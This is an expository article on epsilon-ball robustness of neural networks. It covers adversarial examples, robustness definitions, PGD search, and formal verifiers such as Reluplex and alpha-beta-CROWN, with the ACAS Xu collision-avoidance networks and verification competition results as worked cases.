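# Epsilon-ball robustness of neural networks: specification, verification and use in reinforcement learning

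## What robustness within epsilon requires

A neural network is epsilon-ball robust at a given input if changing that input by epsilon (ε) or less never alters the network's output, or alters it only slightly. The epsilon-ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the given input, which is its centre. Researchers study this property mostly in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several classes, but it also applies to networks that steer aircraft or choose the actions of a reinforcement learning agent. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network meets this condition for all of the infinitely many inputs in the ball, or to find one for which it doesn't.

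A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. If the network labels 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, its input is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. Its output is a list of ten scores, one per digit, and it labels the image with the highest-scoring digit. The network computes these scores through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. Much verification work concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output of a ReLU network is a linear function of its input over any region in which no neuron switches between zero and positive, so the function consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. Training adjusts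 the weights until the network gives the correct labels on most of a dataset.

### Adversarial examples

A network can classify a dataset accurately and still mislabel an item from it after a small change. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a search that starts from a correctly classified image and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For every network and every image studied, the search found an altered image that people could hardly tell from the original. The paper calls such images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs of different things "ostrich".

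A small adversarial change can reduce accuracy more than a much larger random one. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits became almost unreadable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the vulnerability to small input changes that add up. If a neuron has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the weighted sum by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise raises the sum as often as it lowers it, so most of it cancels. Later work has not eliminated the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from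 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in the type of network most common in image recognition.

### The ball and its norm

Local robustness states that no adversarial example exists near one input. Write x for the centre and x′ for any other input. The network is robust at x within ε when

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the label of x′ is the label of x.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Two norms are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

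A radius ε means little unless the norm is also known. For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and a three-pixel image, (0.50, 0.20, 0.98), is changed by (+0.04, −0.04, +0.02). The change has L-infinity size 0.04, so the new image is inside the L-infinity ball, but its L2 size is √(0.0016 + 0.0016 + 0.0004) = 0.06, so the new image is outside the L2 ball. The L-infinity ball is a cube, which Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) also call an "ε-cube" in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. The L2 ball of the same radius is a sphere that fits inside the cube, so robustness in the L-infinity norm implies robustness in the L2 norm at the same ε, but not the reverse. For an image with n pixels, the corners of the cube are at L2 distance ε√n from the centre, which is 28 times ε for a 784-pixel image.

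Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity norm by the limited precision of digital images, which often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to changes that the camera or file format would have discarded, however many pixels they affect. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the norm also suits the many verifiers that need linear constraints, because the L-infinity ball is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each pixel.

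In the three-pixel example, the ball would let the last pixel rise to 1.03, but no image has a pixel brighter than 1. A wrong label there would refute the property, even though the network could never receive that input. Specifications therefore keep only the valid part of the ball. Vehicle is a language for writing such specifications, and its tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* requires every pixel of the altered image to lie between 0 and 1. The last pixel may then range from 0.93 to 1.00. This condition is enough for images, because any list of brightness values in that range is a valid image. Flinkow and colleagues warn that ε-balls suit other inputs less well, since a ball around the numerical encoding of a sentence may contain no other sentence. They add that a controller's inputs are physical quantities, such as speed and angle, for which a separate range per input often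 makes more sense than one shared ε.

### Which changes of output count

The formula above compares the network's label for x′ with its label for the centre, whether or not that label is correct. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines robustness this way. A network can therefore satisfy the definition at an input it misclassifies. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate at such an input guarantees only that the network stays confidently wrong in the neighbourhood. Other papers use the correct label from the dataset instead. The two versions are equivalent when the network classifies the centre correctly. When it misclassifies the centre, the network cannot satisfy the second version, because the centre is itself in the ball.

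In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) classified the competing definitions of robustness and worked out which imply which. In the table, f(x) is the list of output scores at x, and y is the correct label of x.

| Definition | What must hold for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | the label of x′ is y |
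| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ |

Classification robustness makes sense only for a classifier, while standard and Lipschitz robustness also apply to a network whose output is a quantity, such as a rudder angle.

Lipschitz robustness is stronger than standard robustness. If the output changes by at most L times the change in the input, and the input changes by at most ε, then the output changes by at most εL. So LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL). The converse fails because standard robustness sets the same limit everywhere in the ball. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, standard robustness lets the output change by 1 even when the input has changed by only 0.001, while Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 allows a change of only 0.01. Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy standard robustness but violate the Lipschitz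 condition for every L. Such a model must be unboundedly steep near the centre of the ball. A ReLU network always has some finite L, though it may be far larger than δ/ε. In practice, the implication is useful for refutation. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), a counterexample to a property of the standard kind also counts against the corresponding Lipschitz property.

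Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two images of a 7. Suppose δ is 0.05. The network gives the clear image a score of 85% for "7". A small change that lowers the score to 83% satisfies both definitions, and one that lowers it to 45% and changes the label to "9" violates both. The unclear image starts at 51%. A change that raises its score to 91% violates only standard robustness, because the label stays the same. If the score instead drops to 49%, the label flips, which violates only classification robustness.

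The missing link is the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If no score can move by more than δ, the winner can lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ, so a margin above 2δ guarantees that the label stays put. With a Lipschitz constant the margin becomes a radius. Brau and colleagues give the general formula, which for the L-infinity norm on both inputs and outputs is

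guaranteed radius = margin / (2L).

In the L2 norm, the factor of 2 becomes √2. With the factor of 2 and L = 10, the clear 7 has a margin of at least 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and keeps its label within a radius of 0.035. The unclear image may have a margin of only 0.02, which reduces the guaranteed radius to 0.001. If the centre's label is also correct, the network has classification robustness within the guaranteed radius.

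Casadio and colleagues tested these relations on small networks that classified clothing images and German traffic signs, using the verifier Marabou with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. After ordinary training, Marabou established standard robustness for 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the traffic signs. After training that penalised violations of the Lipschitz condition, these figures rose to 100% and 97%. The same networks achieved classification robustness on only 34% and 4.5% of the images, so standard robustness with such a large δ is weak evidence that the label stays the same. No network achieved Lipschitz robustness on any image. This may be due to the verifier as much as the networks, since Casadio and colleagues conclude that verifying this property is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou.

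They recommend avoiding classification robustness when the data include ambiguous items, because it forbids the label from changing even where it should. They also concede that it is the easiest definition to interpret. A requirement that the distance between two lists of scores be at most twice the distance between two pictures, for example, is much harder to interpret. Flinkow and colleagues observe that most verification work still uses classification robustness.

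All of these definitions are local because each concerns one centre, so a proof for one image does not show that the network is robust at another. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which requires similar scores for any two nearby inputs anywhere in a region. Checking it takes two copies of the network in one query, and in 2017 their verifier could do this only for networks of a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for the local version.

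### Smaller and larger radii

If a network is robust at x within ε, it is also robust at x within every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. For the same reason, a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius. Each input therefore has a single critical epsilon, below which the network is robust and above which it is not.

Katz and colleagues note that binary search can find this value. The search starts with a radius known to be safe and one known to be unsafe, queries the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the answer changes. Ten queries shrink an interval of width 0.1 to about 0.0001. If the verifier cannot decide whether a midpoint is safe, the search shows only that the value lies between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest proved unsafe.

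The argument holds only if the condition on the output stays fixed while ε varies, as it does for standard robustness with a fixed δ and for Lipschitz robustness with a fixed L. It fails if δ shrinks along with ε. For example, SR(0.1, 1) implies SR(0.05, 1) but not SR(0.05, 0.5).

The share of robust inputs in a dataset can only fall as ε rises, and the fall can be steep, so a robustness percentage is nearly meaningless without its ε. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, ran verification on ten MNIST networks, using 100 test images for each. The average share proved robust was 81.6% at ε = 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008.

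### Testing and projected gradient descent

Testing cannot cover the whole ball, because it checks individual points and the ball contains infinitely many. Even counting only images with valid pixel values leaves too many to test. If each of 784 pixels may go up one brightness step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, a number with 375 digits.

Random sampling is also likely to miss the points that violate robustness. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that sampling around an image rarely hits. When Casadio and colleagues sampled balls at random, 100% of the samples satisfied standard robustness, and over 98% satisfied a strict form of classification robustness, which requires the correct class to score above a set threshold. Even so, it is possible that almost none of the balls were robust, because a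 single bad point in a ball violates the property.

A better search follows the gradient. Researchers choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse, and compute how it responds to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size α and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

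x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ),

where Π replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside. Take the three-pixel image again, with α = 0.02 and a gradient whose signs stay at (+, −, +). The first step leads to (0.52, 0.18, 1.00). By the third step the first two pixels would reach 0.56 and 0.14, and the projection returns them to 0.55 and 0.15, while the limit on valid pixels holds the last one at 1.00. In a real network the signs can change along the way, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

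PGD disproves the property if it finds a point that the network mislabels, but the property may still be false if it finds none. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods are unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

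### What a verifier can answer

A query to a verifier consists of a network, an input region and a condition on the output. Verifiers usually negate the property, as Katz and colleagues do, and look for an input in the ball to which the network gives some other label. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it reports "unknown" or runs out of time.

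*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules of the annual competition for these programs. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result incurs a 150-point penalty.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to return only genuine counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong proof is much harder to notice. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) tests for wrong proofs using networks with counterexamples planted where PGD has trouble finding them. Every property in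 that benchmark is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove robustness for every query. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they compute conservative bounds on the output instead of its exact range. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds every other class's by at least 0.05 throughout the ball, but the method can prove only that this margin is at least −0.10. The method then returns "unknown" even though the network is robust. Complete methods split such a query into smaller cases, and a network with n ReLU neurons can require up to 2^n of them. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly, and even a complete verifier can run out of time on hard queries.

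The usual summary for a whole test set is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated ε. Undecided inputs count as failures, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share. The share of inputs on which PGD finds no wrong label is an upper bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) similarly note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that, in training, PGD underestimates the worst loss in the ball and conservative bounds overestimate it.

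### Terms from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial description. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that chooses the agent's action from what it observes. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training aims to maximise the return, which is the total of these rewards, often with later ones scaled down by a factor γ below 1 to give r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. An epsilon-ball for such an agent usually has an observation at its centre, and robustness requires the policy to choose the same action, or nearly the same, throughout the ball. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against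 Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalises this setting with an adversary that alters what the agent observes. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the environment continues from the true state.

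## Reluplex and the ACAS Xu aircraft-avoidance networks

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver for ReLU networks and used it to check local robustness in a 300-neuron network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. One earlier method had checked robustness only in a neighbourhood so small that no neuron switched between zero and positive output, and another had checked a finite set of points instead of the whole ball. Reluplex checks the whole ball, including regions where neurons switch.

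### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the situation changes partly at random and the system measures it imperfectly. Solving this model gives the best advisory for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The resulting lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. The designers therefore trained neural networks to replace the table. The final 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

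The table uses seven quantities. Two of them determine which network to use: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, rounded to one of nine values. The other five are the inputs of each network:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the drone's
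- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the digit classifier described earlier selects the digit with the highest.

### From a property to linear constraints

Suppose the network advises "weak right" at the centre of a ball. Reluplex negates the robustness property and searches the ball for an input for which the network gives one of the other four advisories. It encodes the L-infinity ball as lower and upper limits on each input, and each neuron's weighted sum as a linear equation.

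Only the ReLUs are not linear. Write z for a neuron's weighted sum and a for its output. Then a = ReLU(z) means that one of two cases holds:

- active: z ≥ 0 and a = z
- inactive: z ≤ 0 and a = 0

This encoding is exact. Once a case is chosen for every neuron, the query contains only linear constraints, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, can solve it efficiently. But n undecided neurons give 2^n combinations of cases, each a separate linear problem. For 300 neurons this is about 2 × 10^90 problems, so trying every combination is practical only for very small networks.

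### Postponing the choices

The simplex method starts from values that break some of the limits and repairs them one by one. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way. It temporarily allows a neuron's z and a to violate a = max(0, z), repairs them later, and considers the neuron's active and inactive cases separately only if repairs keep failing.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden neurons, whose weighted sums are x and −x. The output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. The query asks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets every value to 0 and proceeds as follows:

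1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the neurons' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron now has z = 0 and a = 0.5, which violates the ReLU, so Reluplex raises z to 0.5.
4. Since z must equal x, x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

All constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 answers the query without any choice between cases.

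If Reluplex has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the query into an active and an inactive case. It avoids many splits by computing limits on each neuron's z. For example, a neuron might have z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, with the ball centred on (0.5, 0.2). With ε = 0.1, z is at least 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.4, so the neuron is active throughout the ball and needs no split. With ε = 0.2, z can be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.9, so the neuron could be active or inactive and may need a split. Smaller balls are therefore easier to verify. Each split also tightens the limits on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the neurons, the rest needed no split.

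If Reluplex finds values that satisfy every constraint, they contain a counterexample, and if every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds. This procedure is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The program uses floating-point numbers for speed and monitors the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring does not guarantee soundness.

### Why the worst case remains

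Postponing choices does not remove the exponential worst case. The proof that verification is NP-complete shows how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, variables are 0 or 1 and every clause must be true. The clause "p or q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)),

which is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the query asks whether the total can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network would thus solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses similar constructions to catch bugs in verifiers, because its author knows in advance which puzzles have solutions.

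Mixed-integer programming offers another exact encoding. It gives each neuron a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and uses a very large constant M:

a ≥ 0, a ≤ M·b, z ≤ M·b, −M·(1 − b) ≤ z − a ≤ M·(1 − b).

Setting b = 1 forces a = z, and setting b = 0 forces a = 0 and z ≤ 0. These are the same two cases as before, and there are again 2^n combinations in the worst case. But now a general-purpose solver chooses between the cases, without any special treatment of ReLUs. Such solvers usually begin by letting b take fractional values. When M is very large, even a tiny b allows almost any a, so this first step rules out very little.

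Katz and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. The commercial solver Gurobi, using the mixed-integer encoding, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison does not show how the two differ at proving that none exists. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still applies the mixed-integer encoding to smaller networks after computing tight bounds on each neuron.

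### The local robustness experiment

Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one of the 45 networks at five arbitrary inputs and five L-infinity radii. The table gives each verdict and the time in seconds.

| Centre | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | proved, 57 | proved, 609 | refuted, 24 | refuted, 239 | refuted, 135 |
| Point 2 | proved, 5 | proved, 57 | proved, 285 | proved, 1,167 | proved, 5,880 |
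| Point 3 | proved, 1 | proved, 53 | proved, 99 | proved, 436 | proved, 863 |
| Point 4 | proved, 7 | proved, 656 | refuted, 1,168 | refuted, 977 | refuted, 2 |
| Point 5 | proved, 6 | proved, 221 | proved, 1,331 | proved, 4,344 | proved, 14,560 |

The critical epsilon is between 0.025 and 0.05 for points 1 and 4, and at least 0.1 for the other three. Proofs of robustness took much longer as the ball grew, rising from 6 seconds to about four hours at point 5. Refutation times show no such trend, because the solver can stop at the first counterexample. At point 4, it needed 2 seconds for the largest ball and almost 20 minutes for a ball half that radius.

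The whole experiment took about nine hours. Seven of the 25 queries would have been enough to fill in the table, because the result at one radius often determines the results at others.

In their follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues tested standard robustness on one of the networks, again at five arbitrary points. They fixed ε at 0.018 and varied δ, the permitted change in each score. They preferred this definition because a point close to the boundary between two advisories may reasonably change its label under a tiny perturbation. Three points passed at δ = 0.01, a fourth at 0.02 and the last only at 0.03. The last proof took 10.6 hours, or 2.5 hours when five machines shared it.

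### Global properties of the same networks

Most of the *Reluplex* evaluation concerned ten other properties, called φ1 to φ10, which have no centre and no ε. Each gives a range for every input in physical units and a condition on the advisory. Property φ2, for example, covers every situation in which

- the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away, which is over ten miles
- the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more
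- the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less.

The two angles can take any value. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score of the five.

Katz and colleagues checked φ2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and Reluplex reported a violation in 35 of them. They later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the property, which was based on its writers' own idea of sensible behaviour. A counterexample to φ8, by contrast, revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

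Unlike local robustness, global properties can also allow the controller more than one acceptable action. Property φ3 requires only that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, so any of the four turns is acceptable. Flinkow and colleagues argue that controllers generally need properties of this kind, which rule out unsafe actions without prescribing a single correct one.

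### Balls without a dataset

Flinkow and colleagues also note that the ACAS Xu training data are not public. An image classifier's test set provides natural centres for the balls and a correct label for each. The five points in the robustness experiment were not a sample of real encounters and had no correct labels. Three of them were robust at ε = 0.1, but this does not mean that about 60% of real encounters would be. Certified accuracy cannot be calculated either, because it requires correct labels. The lookup table could have provided them, but the experiment checked only whether the network's output stayed the same within each ball.

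The radius is also hard to interpret, because a single ε for distances, angles and speeds makes sense only after rescaling. If every input is rescaled so that its full range has length 1, ε = 0.1 allows changes of about 6,000 feet in the distance and 36 degrees in each angle. The correct advisory might well change within a ball that large.

MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a 2026 exercise for users of the company's software, avoids both problems by choosing a recognisable encounter. The intruder is 15,000 feet away, directly to the left, and the network advises "weak right". The exercise varies only the speeds of the two aircraft. It proves that the advisory stays the same when they change by up to 3%, and a more precise method extends this to 8%. At 25% it finds a counterexample in which the network switches to "clear of conflict". The exercise explains that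 this is reasonable because a much slower intruder poses no threat, a judgement that is possible only when the centre and the radius have a physical meaning.

In their follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues called the choice of points and radii an open problem and suggested using the distribution of the training data. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) objected in *DeepSafe* that checks around a few individual points give "very limited guarantees", and proposed a data-driven search for whole regions in which the network is robust. Some of the regions they found were safe only in the weaker sense that the network never gave an input in them one particular wrong label.

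### The benchmark in 2026

The 2017 run times are out of date. The verifier Marabou has succeeded Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks. The ten global properties remain in use as a competition benchmark, which contains no epsilon-balls. The benchmark checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and each of the other properties on one network, for a total of 186 queries. Each query has a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three verifiers solved all 186, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

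The published results number the queries without naming the properties, but the verdicts are consistent with queries ordered by property and then by network. If so, the verifier PyRAT proved φ1 for every network in under three seconds each, whereas Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for 41 of them and timed out on the other four. Property φ7, on which Reluplex also timed out, turns out to be false, and alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. PyRAT and alpha-beta-CROWN both ran on machines with graphics processors, which accounts for some of their speed.

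Under the same reading, the results for φ2 conflict. Of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, the 2026 verifiers proved the property for two, whereas Reluplex had proved it for only one. Rounding errors in Reluplex may explain the difference.

The original queries are now too easy to distinguish the best verifiers from one another. Another 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks from ACAS Xu and other sources so that each computes the same function as before but has more undecided neurons.

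## Alpha-beta-CROWN and the 2026 verification competition

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in both 2025 and 2026. Reluplex searches for values that satisfy every constraint, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin of the correct class over the whole ball. If this bound is above zero, no counterexample exists. Otherwise, the tool splits the query into cases and computes a bound for each, many at a time, on a graphics processor. It builds on a procedure called CROWN, and alpha and beta stand for sets of adjustable numbers that later versions added.

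A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. The ball is centred on (0, 0), so x₁ and x₂ each range from −ε to ε. The hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The correct class always scores 1 and the only other class scores h₁ + h₂. The margin is therefore 1 − h₁ − h₂, and the network is robust if the margin stays positive throughout the ball. With more classes, the verifier must bound the smallest margin between the correct class and any other class, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban call the worst-case logit difference in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026).

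### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit, one layer at a time. In the example, both weighted sums lie between −2ε and 2ε, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2ε. The rival score is then at most 4ε, and the margin is at least 1 − 4ε. This proves robustness for any ε below 1/4.

The bound is too pessimistic because no single input brings both neurons to 2ε. The first reaches it only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε). Bounding each neuron separately discards the fact that both depend on the same x₂.

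### Linear relaxation

CROWN keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. The neuron needs these lines only if it is undecided, with l below 0 and u above it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, give the bounds for this case as

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). In the example l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + ε.

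CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Both h₁ and h₂ reduce the margin, so CROWN replaces each with its upper line. The margin is at least 1 − 2ε − (z₁ + z₂)/2.
2. It then substitutes the weighted sums. Since z₁ + z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, the x₂ terms cancel, and the margin is at least 1 − 2ε − x₁.
3. The smallest value of this expression in the ball is at x₁ = ε, which gives 1 − 3ε.

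In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the first two steps for each layer until only the inputs remain. The last step is always quick because the minimum of a linear function over an L-infinity ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

The new bound proves robustness for ε below 1/3. It is still not exact, because the upper line allows an output of ε when z = 0, where the true output is 0. This gap shrinks with the ball, which is one reason small radii are easier to verify.

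### Optimised slopes: alpha

The slope α had no effect above, because both hidden neurons count against the correct class. It matters when a neuron's output increases the margin, since CROWN then needs the lower line. Suppose h₁ adds to the score of the correct class instead, so that the margin is 1 + h₁ − h₂. Replacing h₁ with αz₁ and h₂ with its upper line gives

margin ≥ 1 − ε + (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂.

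At ε = 0.4, a slope of α = 1 gives a lower bound of −0.2, which is too low to prove robustness. The bound rises to 0 at α = 0.75 and to 0.2, the exact minimum, at α = 0.5.

Alpha-beta-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes how the bound responds to each slope, adjusts all the slopes slightly and repeats. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time and still be sound.

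Older verifiers passed the relaxed problem to a linear programming solver, which keeps both of the lower lines h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Wang and colleagues prove that CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bound as such a solver if both use the same limits l and u for every neuron. Their method can also optimise the slopes used to compute l and u, which tightens the upper lines and can yield a better bound than the solver's.

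### Branch and bound

In the original example with ε = 0.4, linear relaxation gives a margin of at least −0.2. The network is robust, but this bound doesn't prove it. Branch and bound splits the query into a case where z₁ ≥ 0 and a case where z₁ ≤ 0. The first neuron is linear in each case and no longer needs a relaxation. The tool then computes a new bound for each case and splits again where necessary:

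- Whole ball: margin at least −0.2, undecided
  - z₁ ≤ 0: margin at least 0.2, proved
  - z₁ ≥ 0: margin at least −0.2, undecided
    - z₂ ≤ 0: margin at least 0.2, proved
    - z₂ ≥ 0: margin at least 0.2, proved

If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and the rival scores at most 2ε = 0.8. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the upper line for h₂ still gives the rival a maximum score of 3ε = 1.2, at the corner (ε, ε). After a further split on the second neuron, the rival's score is exactly x₁ + x₂ or 2x₁, neither of which exceeds 0.8. The proof needs only three cases, although two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive.

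| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Bound at ε = 0.4 | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | −0.6 | ε < 1/4 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 − 3ε | −0.2 | ε < 1/3 |
| Splitting both neurons | 1 − 2ε (exact) | 0.2 | ε < 1/2 |

For ε above 1/2, the point (ε, 0) is a counterexample. Both hidden neurons output ε there, so the rival scores 2ε, more than 1. De Palma and colleagues describe a version of branch and bound that looks for a counterexample before it bounds each case. Whether PGD finds this one depends on where it starts. With ε = 0.6, a search from (0.1, 0) moves straight to (0.6, 0), where the rival scores 1.2. A search from (−0.3, 0) never moves, because both neurons output 0 around that point, so the gradient is zero.

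A verifier can also split the ball. Cutting the example's ball in half at x₂ = 0 raises the bound on each half from −0.2 to about −0.07, which is still negative, so a proof would need further cuts. Splitting the ball suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. For images, which have thousands of inputs, De Palma and colleagues prefer to split on neurons because it is more effective.

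The order of the splits affects the running time. One common rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. A refinement computes bounds for the most promising candidates before choosing among them. On one set of 100 queries about a small image classifier, the refinement cut the average time of Wang and colleagues' verifier from 226 seconds to 118.

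### Split constraints: beta

The condition z₁ ≤ 0 also removes half of the ball, because only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 satisfy it. Plain CROWN still takes the minimum over the whole ball. This did not weaken the bounds in the tree above, because the worst points happened to satisfy the conditions. But if the network had another neuron with the weighted sum 2x₁ + x₂, that sum could reach 3ε in the whole ball but only ε where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

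Beta-CROWN builds the condition into the bound with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 up. Since x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) can only increase the expression:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

With β = 0, the right-hand side can reach 3ε, as before. With β = 1, it equals x₁, so its maximum drops to the exact value, ε. The tool gives each split neuron its own β and optimises these multipliers together with the slopes. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound.

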